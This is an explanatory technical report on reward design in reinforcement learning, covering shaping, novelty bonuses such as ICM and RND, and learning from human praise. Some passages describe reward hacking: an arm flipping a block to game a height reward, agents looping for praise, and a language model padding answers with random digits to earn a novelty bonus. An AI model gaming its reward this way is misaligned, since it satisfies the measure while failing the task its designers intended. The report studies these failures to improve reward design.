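Shaping is also limited in methods that learn from the total reward of an attempt. If γ is 1 and the final potential is zero, shaping changes that total by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at a problem because they all start in the same state. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the shaping cancels out. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they still get equal scores, even if three of them found the key.

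A policy-gradient method that weights each action by the rewards that follow it does slightly better. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the weight of every action in s, which may reduce noise but doesn't help the agent tell which action was better. Actions before the key gain nothing, because Φ is zero there and a later penalty cancels the bonus for picking up the key. Potential-based shaping mainly helps agents that update their estimates before an attempt is over, as Q-learning does after every step. Designers who train on whole attempts have to use a reward that does not cancel, and so lose the guarantee.

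### Distance as a reward

One reward that does not cancel is based on the agent's distance from the goal at the end of the attempt. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied tasks in which the agent succeeds by ending close enough to a goal. A successful attempt earns 1, and any other earns minus its final distance. This amounts to using the distance as a potential and deliberately not setting it to zero at the end. Reaching the goal still earns the highest reward, so the change seems harmless.

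But an agent may have to move away from the goal before it can reach it. The researchers trained agents in a maze with walls, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. With the distance reward, the agent consistently learned to go along a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. Any small change to this behaviour left the agent further from the goal and earned less reward, so training kept returning to it. Such a policy is a local optimum, which means it is better than all similar policies but worse than a very different one. The distance reward also failed every time with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze.

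The remedy, which the researchers call Sibling Rivalry, runs the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each attempt that fails then receives

min(0, distance to the other attempt's end − distance to the goal)

If both attempts stop at the same dead end 3 units from the goal, each gets a reward of −3. If they stop 3 and 5 units from the goal and 4 units from each other, the nearer one gets 0 and the other −1. Stopping where the other attempt stopped therefore lowers the reward, which pushes the agent out of the dead end. The algorithm usually leaves the nearer attempt out of training, unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended very close together.

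With Sibling Rivalry, PPO found the goal in all five runs on the first maze. Hindsight experience replay found it in one run of five. A novelty bonus based on prediction errors did no better, and another novelty bonus never found the goal. Sibling Rivalry needs a simulator that can repeat the same start and goal, and a measure of distance between end states. That distance is easier to define for positions in a maze than for stages of a software repair.

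These experiments show that training can produce a bad policy even when the reward's best policy is the right one. They are not a counterexample to the theorem, because they did not test potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a distance potential would start a Q-learning agent with high estimates for the same misleading corridor. The agent would have to unlearn those estimates through experience, and might never do so if it explored too little.

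### Paying only a lower-level controller

Another safeguard is to split the agent in two and keep the subgoal reward away from the part that chooses goals. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) built such an agent, h-DQN, from two deep Q-networks, which are neural networks trained by Q-learning. The upper network, the meta-controller, takes the state as input and picks a goal, such as the key. The lower network, the controller, takes the state and the goal and chooses individual actions until the agent reaches the goal or the attempt ends. If the attempt hasn't ended, the meta-controller then picks again.

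The controller receives an internal reward for reaching the goal it was given. The meta-controller receives only the outcome reward that accumulates while the controller pursues that goal. In the key-and-door room, the meta-controller would receive nothing for sending the controller back to the key 46 times, so its rewards would not favor returning to the key over going to the door.

The controller's reward doesn't depend on what happens after it reaches its goal, so it may take a route to the key that leaves it badly placed to reach the door. The meta-controller can only choose among goals that the controller reaches in this short-sighted way.

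Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the idea without neural networks on a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and the attempt ends when it enters the first. Moving left always works, but a move to the right succeeds only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The final reward is 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 if it hasn't. Plain Q-learning learned to go left immediately, which earns 0.01. The two-level agent, with every state available as a goal, averaged about 0.13.

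That result is better than it looks, because no policy can average more than 0.208. Even an agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state before the first only one time in five. The two-level agent was also still making some choices at random.

The researchers then tested the new agent on Montezuma's Revenge, where the first key is worth 100 points and opening a door with it another 300. An ordinary deep Q-network scored 0, and the best earlier system of this kind averaged 4.16. The researchers first trained the agent's controller on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both levels together for another 2 million. The agent learned easy goals such as the middle ladder first, and by the end it scored around 400 points per attempt, the total for the key and one door.

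Kulkarni and colleagues built an object detector to pick out candidate goals such as ladders, doors and the key. The meta-controller learned from the score that the key was valuable, but the detector had already reduced the screen to a short list of places worth reaching, which is a large part of the exploration problem. The researchers listed automatic object discovery among the things their agent would need to play the whole game. The result is good evidence for separating the two rewards, but weaker evidence that an agent can find its own subgoals.

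### Choosing and sizing a subgoal reward

1. Look for events that every successful attempt has to include, using demonstrations or recorded successes if there are any. Space them so that the agent can get from each to the next by chance. In the strict room, rewards at every fifth step would cut the search to about 4,100 attempts, far fewer than with a reward at the key alone.

2. Define each event so that the agent can't trigger it without making progress. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent simply turned the block over.

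3. If the agent learns from value estimates after each step, use a potential and set it to zero whenever an attempt ends. If it learns only from whole attempts, pay for each subgoal once per attempt, and let the agent see which ones it has already collected. Where the agent has separate levels, pay the lower one.

4. Keep a potential between zero and the final reward when the estimates start at zero, and let it rise with each subgoal. The expected return from each stage is a good guide to how much. The policy theorem covers only the environment used in training, so an agent may still go on picking up keys it has no use for elsewhere.

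5. A reward paid once needs more care, because it can favour a detour. Suppose the room also had an unlocked exit, worth 1 and 12 steps from the start. Going straight there returns 0.90, against 0.83 for the key and the door. A single payment of 0.5 at the key would raise the longer route to 1.28, and the payment would have to stay below about 0.076 to leave the exit ahead.

6. Check the effect on risky choices too. Suppose a cautious route always reaches the key but leaves time for the door on only half of the attempts, while a fast route reaches both 60% of the time and otherwise neither. Without discounting, a payment of c makes them worth 0.5 + c and 0.6 + 0.6c. The fast route, which opens the door more often, stays ahead only if c is below 0.25.

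7. Before training, work out the largest return an agent could get without finishing the task, and compare it with the return for finishing. For the first design in this room, that comparison was 13.85 against 1.28.

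## Rewarding novelty and surprise

The designer has to know that the key matters to reward the agent for picking it up, but can add a novelty bonus without knowing this, because an agent looking for unfamiliar situations may come across the key. The bonus is meant to shrink as a situation becomes familiar, so that the agent can't keep collecting reward by repeating a single event, as it could when every pick-up earned 0.5.

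### Counting visits

The oldest version counts. On the nth visit to a state, or the nth use of an action in a state, the agent earns

β/√n

With a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of visits and β is 0.1, the agent receives 0.1 the first time, 0.05 the fourth time and 0.01 the hundredth. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) relate the square root to the agent's uncertainty about an action's reward and consequences, which also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A bonus of β/n fades faster, but they cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus this small can guarantee near-optimal exploration. Over 10,000 visits, an agent collects 19.9 from β/√n and only 0.98 from β/n.

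In the strict room, an agent that counts how often it has tried each action at each position, and plans ahead with the bonuses, opens the door after at most 60 failures, as it did with an optimistic start. An untried action earns a bonus of 0.1, while a wrong action that the agent has tried once earns 0.071 and ends the attempt. Even when the nearest untried action is 19 steps away, its discounted bonus is 0.1 × 0.99¹⁹, or 0.083, so the agent walks there and never repeats a mistake.

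That calculation works only if the agent recognises a position when it returns to it. In an Atari game, almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so nearly every count is zero.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table of counts with a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens it has trained on. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. In an exact table with N visits to this screen out of n altogether, these would be

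ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If training the model on a screen raises the screen's predicted probability from 0.0010 to 0.0011, its pseudo-count is about 10. The screen may be new, but the model has trained on enough similar ones that it counts as moderately familiar. The researchers used a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.016 for this one.

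The density model has to learn more and more slowly, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains. If every update instead moves the model a fixed fraction α towards the latest screen, that screen's probability rises from ρ to ρ′ = ρ + α(1 − ρ), and its pseudo-count is ρ(1 − α)/α. With α at 0.001, a screen that makes up 1% of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 10 however often the agent sees it, so the bonus never fades.

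Most published agents scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The researchers had also changed how the agent computed its learning targets, which helped with and without the bonus.

### Prediction error

Another way to measure novelty is to train a forward model, which predicts what the agent will see next from what it sees now and the action it takes. The bonus is the size of the model's error. Predictions usually improve with training, so errors should be largest in unfamiliar places.

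Some prediction errors never go away. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the exact position of each leaf, so an agent that gets a bonus for errors in predicting pixels could watch the tree indefinitely.

Their solution, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), predicts a compressed description of the screen. A network turns each screen s into a list of numbers φ(s), called features. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training the network on this task gives it no reason to encode the leaves, because they don't help with the guess. A forward model then predicts the next features, and the bonus is

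(η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) the actual features of the next screen, and η a scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a 3D game, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest somewhere in nine connected rooms. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, an ordinary policy-gradient agent never found it, while the agent with ICM learned to find it every time. Replacing 40% of the screen with white noise did not affect ICM's results, but it badly hurt those of a version that predicted pixels. An agent given random numbers in place of the bonus never reached the vest. From 350 steps away, the ICM agent succeeded in two runs out of three.

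The same agent learned to cross about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It then got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. A bonus can only reinforce novelty that the agent has already reached, so the agent faced the same exploration problem at the pit on a smaller scale.

On the third level, further training with only the curiosity bonus made the agent perform worse. A policy trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after more training there. According to Pathak and colleagues, the agent could not get past a difficult point and had grown used to everything before it, so the bonus almost vanished and the policy degenerated.

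### The noisy television

Researchers call the trouble with unpredictable events the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that stays in front of a television showing static. A fair coin is enough to cause it. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the forward model's best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on every flip, no matter how long it trains.

Suppose the key-and-door room has such a coin at the start and the bonus equals the squared error. An agent that flips the coin for all 100 steps collects a discounted total of 15.8, while one that goes straight to the door earns 0.83. Even the last 20 flips are worth more than opening the door, so the best policy never opens it.

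Schmidhuber in 1991, and later Oudeyer and colleagues, proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead. If eₙ is the model's expected error after n observations, this bonus, called learning progress, is

eₙ − eₙ₊₁

A model that begins by always predicting heads has an expected error of 0.5, which falls to 0.25 as it learns that the coin is fair. The agent is rewarded for each reduction in error, so its rewards add up to 0.25 no matter how many times it flips the coin, and they stop once the error reaches 0.25.

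Learning progress better defines what the agent should look for, but it is hard to measure. The training system can compute prediction error directly, but it has to estimate how much each experience improved the model. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to make that estimate.

ICM ignores static that the agent can't influence, but it is more vulnerable when the agent produces the randomness itself, for example by flipping a coin or changing a television channel. Encoding the result then helps the inverse model predict the agent's action. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this weakness in a 3D maze containing a television that the agent could control.

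### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the randomness from the prediction task. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor f̂ trains on the agent's observations to give the same output as the target. The bonus for reaching s′ is

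‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, and the predictor gets better at reproducing it for the kinds of screen it has trained on. The researchers checked this on images of handwritten digits by training the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of a second digit. Its error on the second digit fell as the number of examples rose.

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

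- too little experience of similar situations
- randomness in the thing predicted
- a model that lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task
- a training process that fails to find the best predictor.

Only the first source of error indicates novelty. RND removes randomness as a source because the target always gives the same output for the same screen, and it removes the third source because the predictor can be the same kind of network as the target. Imperfect training can still cause error. In the coin example, the predictor learns the target's outputs for the two faces and the bonus fades. A television with an endless supply of different pictures could still keep the agent watching for a long time, because every picture is new.

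To test the idea, the researchers trained agents on six hard Atari games with PPO alone, with PPO and a forward-model bonus, and with PPO and RND. The two bonuses differed only in their prediction task. The table gives final average scores.

| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
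| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent ran into a version of the noisy-television problem. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, so that it couldn't memorise a fixed sequence. At the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across, and it ended up moving back and forth between them.

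Most RND runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally completed the first level. Results varied widely between runs, partly because they depended heavily on early choices, such as whether the agent left the first room by the left or the right.

The runs that rewarded agents only for novelty, and not for the game score, are better evidence about the bonus itself. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. In the best setting, four runs out of five reached a score of 6,700 at some point, because an agent has to collect keys and open doors to see new rooms. The scores didn't stay that high, because once picking up a key became routine, the agent had no reason to keep doing it.

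### Attraction to danger

The RND agents also developed a habit that Burda and colleagues called "dancing with skulls". After collecting all the game rewards it could reliably get, an agent would jump back and forth over a moving skull, step between laser gates, or get on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and stay in, and so remain rare in the agent's experience. This is mostly harmless in a game, but a robot that sought out rare situations in the same way could damage itself.

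RND also didn't help with long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to walk past two easier doors and save the keys. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the novelty reward further on was too small and too distant to outweigh those points. The agents finished the level only when they saved the keys by chance.

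### Beyond Montezuma's Revenge

By 2019 researchers were commonly tuning their bonuses on this one game, each with a different learning algorithm and amount of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) compared the main bonuses under the same conditions. They added each one to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, and trained for 200 million frames. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value except for an occasional random action.

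On Montezuma's Revenge, RND did no better than two older pseudo-count methods. All three averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline, while ICM scored only slightly above it. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses brought no visible improvement, and on Gravitar the baseline was clearly better. Across 60 games, gains on a few were roughly offset by losses on others. Neither tuning the bonuses on easier games nor training for a billion frames on the hard ones changed these findings.

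This is strong evidence that a bonus tuned on one game won't reliably help on others, but weaker evidence against RND as its inventors used it. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that the researchers added only RND's bonus, without other techniques that had been critical to its performance.

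On Venture, PPO scored nothing without a bonus and 1,859 with RND, while Rainbow did about as well with ε-greedy exploration as with any bonus. The two sets of results could be reconciled if some of the apparent benefit of a bonus comes from making up for a weak learning algorithm, much as the designed reward made up for the simulated bird's poor memory.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent of this kind to beat a standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. The agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own bonus weight and discount. A simple selection algorithm, called a bandit, tracks which policies have recently scored best and uses them more often, while still trying the others. In some games, the bandit mostly selected policies with strong bonuses and short horizons early in training, then ones with weaker bonuses and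 longer horizons.

The novelty bonus explains only part of Agent57's success. A related agent with the same kind of bandit but no bonus beat the human score on 54 games and had a higher median score than Agent57. Skiing, the last game on which Agent57 passed the human score, gives its reward only at the end of a run, and the key there was a discount factor of 0.9999. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion, equivalent to about 41 years of play, for Skiing.

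Later work reduced the amount of training needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that the agent MEME scored about 862,000 on Asterix after 200 million frames, compared with 763,000 for Agent57 after 90 billion. On Alien, MEME scored 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had 3,100 after a billion and eventually reached 253,000. With scores this high, Atari results are now mainly useful as a record of how the methods developed, and a designer with a new task will probably have to test a bonus on that task from scratch.

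### Setting up a bonus

**Separate value estimates.** The task reward and the novelty bonus can favor opposite behavior. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrate this with a 15 by 15 room, empty except for a coin that gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. A policy trained for the coin should take the shortest path to it, while a policy trained mainly for novelty should avoid it and visit the other squares. A single network estimating values for both policies failed to learn the shortest path as the bonus weight increased. With a separate network for each reward, the agent worked across a much wider range of weights.

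In RND, a network with two outputs estimates the future outcome reward (the game score) and the future bonus separately, and the agent adds the two estimates. Separate estimates had no advantage when the two rewards were otherwise treated alike. But they allowed the researchers to use a discount factor of 0.999 for the outcome reward and 0.99 for the bonus, which greatly improved performance. Raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 as well made performance worse.

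**Normalisation.** Prediction errors differ in size from game to game and shrink during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. They also rescale every observation to a standard range, which matters more than usual because the target network is fixed and can't adapt to the scale of its inputs. If those inputs vary too little, the network's outputs barely change from one screen to the next and are little use for detecting novelty.

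No single weight for an intrinsic bonus suits every task. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tuned the weight of an ICM bonus separately for five small grid worlds and chose values between 0.1 and 0.000001. Designers should expect to try weights across several orders of magnitude and to judge each by the outcome reward alone.

A designer has to decide whether novelty bonuses from later attempts still count when the agent dies. If they don't, the agent loses any bonuses it could have earned later by dying, which can make it too cautious. Burda and colleagues counted RND bonuses across attempts, and the agents found more rooms. They counted game rewards only within each attempt, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat.

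An end-of-attempt signal can also reveal the task. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal when testing agents driven only by curiosity. With features from an inverse model, these agents still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Random play is easy to beat, however, and the researchers suspect that game designers deliberately place new things where players should go.

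**Resetting novelty.** If familiarity lasts for the whole of training, the agent eventually earns nothing for the route to the frontier and may stop going there. If novelty resets with every attempt, the agent can earn the same bonuses again each time. Agent57 combines the two by multiplying:

bonus = novelty within this attempt × min(max(α, 1), 5)

where α measures novelty over the whole of training, using RND. A place the agent has never seen can earn up to five times the usual bonus. The multiplier never drops below 1, so a familiar place still earns something on the first visit in each attempt. That keeps the agent moving through the rooms it knows, but it also means that this part of the bonus never disappears, which is another reason to have some policies with a weight of zero.

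### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The shaping theorem covers rewards based on a score for each state. A novelty bonus depends on the agent's history, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Forbes and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 with two methods, potential-based intrinsic motivation and Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). Both subtract each bonus later in the same attempt, with an adjustment for discounting.

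Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.1 for reaching a new square and receives a penalty ten steps later that cancels it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty is 0.1/0.99¹⁰, or about 0.111, so its discounted value equals the bonus. As with potential-based shaping, the best policy stays the same. Any benefit comes from the agent seeing the bonus before it has learned to expect the penalty.

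Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested GRM in grid worlds. Most of these could also be learned without a bonus, so that they had a baseline. They used three bonuses: visit counts, ICM, and a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices. They trained ten agents for each combination of map and method.

Two of the maps resemble this report's running example, with a key, a locked door and a goal beyond it. On the smaller one, agents without a bonus failed in two runs out of ten, and those with a count bonus learned fastest. GRM slowed learning. On the larger map, only the count bonus worked, in four runs out of ten without GRM and six with it. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

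The bonuses hurt performance on a map with four connected rooms, where agents could learn without them. Five of the six versions ended with a lower average reward than the baseline, and the agents spent too long wandering inside rooms. On a map where the agent had to open two doors in order, it succeeded in all ten runs with the count bonus, eight without any bonus, and seven with the GRM version.

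The researchers also compared where the trained agents spent their time, on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. GRM brought some agents closer to the baseline and moved others further away. On the empty map, for example, it increased the count bonus agent's distance from the baseline from 0.42 to 0.79. This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns the best policy and not the one an agent has reached when training stops. Distance from the baseline isn't necessarily bad either, since some baseline agents took inefficient routes.

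Training was probably short. The paper gives conflicting figures of 2 million, 10 million and 20.48 million frames, and its listed settings multiply out to about 2 million. The results are a reasonable warning against relying on GRM's guarantee in a short run, but they are weak evidence of what would happen with much more training.

EIPO, which Chen, Hong and colleagues introduced in 2022, controls the weight instead. It trains the agent under the constraint that pursuing the bonus must not reduce its outcome reward below that of a policy trained on outcome reward alone. As Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe it, the algorithm raises the weight when exploration is needed and lowers it when it isn't. The constraint can do little before the first success, when both policies earn zero, but the agent also has the least to lose by exploring then. A simpler method by Behboudian and colleagues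 gradually reduces the added reward to zero by the end of training.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

Counting exact states fails with language models, as it does with Atari screens, because the same long answer or screen almost never appears twice. A bonus for unusual text also creates a noisy-television problem, since a model could keep earning the bonus by ending every answer with a random ten-digit number. Its answers would hardly ever repeat, and no amount of training would make the digits predictable.

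Applying ICM's approach here could mean measuring novelty on something that filler text can't change, such as the final answer or the sequence of tools the model called. If the model has given the same wrong answer 100 times, a count bonus for giving it again is small, and a different answer earns more. The bonus still doesn't distinguish sensible new answers from others, and a hard problem may have a vast number of wrong ones.

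GRPO makes the weight harder to set because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail and one of them earns a novelty bonus of 0.001. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer, and a bonus of 0.1 or 0.00001 would give the same result. But if one of the other attempts is correct, the bonus of 0.001 has almost no effect.

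A small weight therefore limits the bonus only in groups that contain both successes and failures. When every attempt fails, the model learns only from the bonus, which may be acceptable because it would otherwise learn nothing from the group. When every attempt succeeds, the bonus pushes the model away from its usual correct answer, so a designer may prefer to switch it off for those groups. The Dr. GRPO variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus keeps its chosen size in every group.

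## Training with praise and criticism from a person

A novelty bonus draws the agent to anything unfamiliar, whether or not it helps the agent reach its goal. A person who knows the task can quickly tell whether it does. In the simplest setup, the person presses one button for good moves and another for bad ones, and the training program turns each press into a number such as +1 or −1. The designer then has to decide how the learning algorithm interprets that number.

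### Four readings of "good"

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and the teacher responds with feedback h. The program could treat h as a reward to be summed, a judgement of the action's long-run value, an advantage, or a label for the right action. The table shows the update under each interpretation, and its last column shows what happens if the teacher gives +1 at first but only +0.5 once the agent has learned the action.

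| Reading of h | Update | Effect of the later +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to be summed | Q(s,a) moves towards h + γ max Q(s′,b) | The estimate for a falls |
| Long-run value | The estimate for a moves towards h | The estimate for a falls |
| Advantage | The probability of a changes in proportion to h | The agent takes a more often |
| Label | A positive h counts as one vote that a is right | The program grows more confident in a |

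The difference matters because teachers tend to praise an action less once the learner has mastered it. Under the first two readings, this drop in praise counts against an action the teacher still approves of.

Griffith and colleagues used the fourth reading in *Policy Shaping* (2013). They assume that each of the teacher's labels is correct with some probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and the odds were even at the start, the probability that it is the right action is

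C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, the probability that an action is right is 80% after one "right" label, 94% after two, and 98% after three. The program multiplies these probabilities by those from the agent's own learning and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the agent can also use an outcome reward. An occasional slip by the teacher does little harm, because a later label can cancel it. But the method ignores the strength of the praise, and it assumes that the teacher would label an action the same way however the agent was behaving at the time.

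### TAMER: praise as long-run value

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method that in effect uses the second reading. They argue that an attentive teacher has already considered where a move will lead before pressing the button. The agent therefore does not need to add up later praise, which removes most of the credit assignment problem.

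The program trains a model Ĥ(s,a) to predict the teacher's response. After each response, it corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error

h − Ĥ(s,a)

and the agent takes whichever action has the highest prediction. If the teacher gives no response, the program changes nothing, since the teacher may have stopped watching. The agent usually doesn't need random exploration either, because criticism lowers the prediction for a bad move until another move looks better.

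In fast tasks the program also has to work out which action the teacher meant. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks between two hills to build up speed, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. There they spread each response evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the teacher presses the button just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

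Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, with a falling piece's final position counting as one action. Knox and Stone allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment. By their third game, the agents were clearing an average of 65.9 lines per game. Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that Knox and Stone trained on the game's own reward, was clearing only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

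Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually did far better. One of them learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared about 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the human teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Their feedback helped the agent learn very quickly at first, but an agent that learns only from a teacher is limited by what the teacher can recognise as good play.

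### COACH: praise as advantage

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argued that people judge an action by how much better or worse it is than the agent's current behaviour, which is what an advantage measures. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. A teacher who praises an action early in training and criticises it later may therefore be consistent.

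Their algorithm, COACH, puts the teacher's response into the policy-gradient update where the estimated advantage would normally go:

Δθ = α · h · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable weights, α is the step size, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in which changing the weights makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the agent taking some actions more often than others. If the responses equal the true advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum.

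To test whether people give feedback this way, the researchers had online participants train a virtual dog to cross a grid without stepping on certain squares. The dog's first two attempts were bad, passable or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third attempt, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, people whose dog had been bad gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, while those whose dog had been passable gave it −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8.

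People's feedback clearly depended on how the dog had behaved before, but it only roughly matches the definition of an advantage. A step that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, yet people gave the dog −18.3 when its behavior was passable and hadn't changed. They were probably also comparing its route with the shortest one.

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on camera images. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the teacher built up from simpler behaviours, partly because it forgot earlier lessons.

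The researchers traced the forgetting to faint praise. They used TAMER to train the robot to stay still when it saw the ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. For staying still, they gave many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The teacher then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward, because the single reward had pulled the estimate for staying below the estimate for moving. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

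This convincingly demonstrates a flaw in TAMER, but it is weaker evidence that COACH would suit ordinary users. The only teacher was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked, and the results describe behaviour without giving success rates. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the teacher's responses represent rewards, advantages or the right policy. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

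### Walking back and forth for praise

The first reading, praise as a reward to be summed, needs no new algorithm, but it can reward an agent more for stepping back and forth than for reaching the goal. In a corridor with the goal four steps from the start, a teacher might give +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back. Without discounting, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns 4, while one that alternates forward and back for 100 steps earns 50 − 25 = 25.

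If the agent knows that it has exactly 100 steps, it can earn slightly more, 28, by stepping back and forth 48 times and then using the last four steps to reach the goal.

Discounting helps only if it is severe. An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn 1, or it can first step back and return, which makes the total

−0.5 + γ + γ²

This is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.82. At a γ of 0.99, the teacher would have to give nearly 25 for the final step to make finishing worthwhile. A penalty of at least 1 for each step back would also remove the incentive, much as potential-based shaping does, but the teacher would have to know to do this.

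In their 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem and argued that human teachers are especially likely to cause it. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive reward than negative in total. Some of them were watching Tetris agents that rarely cleared a line.

Knox and Stone first took models of 19 teachers' feedback from Mountain Car and used each model's predictions as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance. With a γ of 1, all 19 did, after performing well at first. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents and saw that each was repeating a circuit. All 19 agents collected more predicted praise with a γ of 1 than with a γ of 0, even though they did the task worse.

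Those teachers had originally trained agents that ignored future praise, and they might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained an agent that used its assigned discount factor, γ, from the beginning. The agent had to reach a goal in a 30-square grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The higher the γ, the fewer agents reached the goal all five times. Compared with a γ of 0, the difference was statistically significant at 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.7. Each group had only seven to ten people.

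Some teachers tried to adapt. One, whose agent had a γ of 0.9, noticed that praise had little effect and only punishment seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 resulting sets of feedback contained at least one circuit with a net positive reward.

### Why people create these circuits

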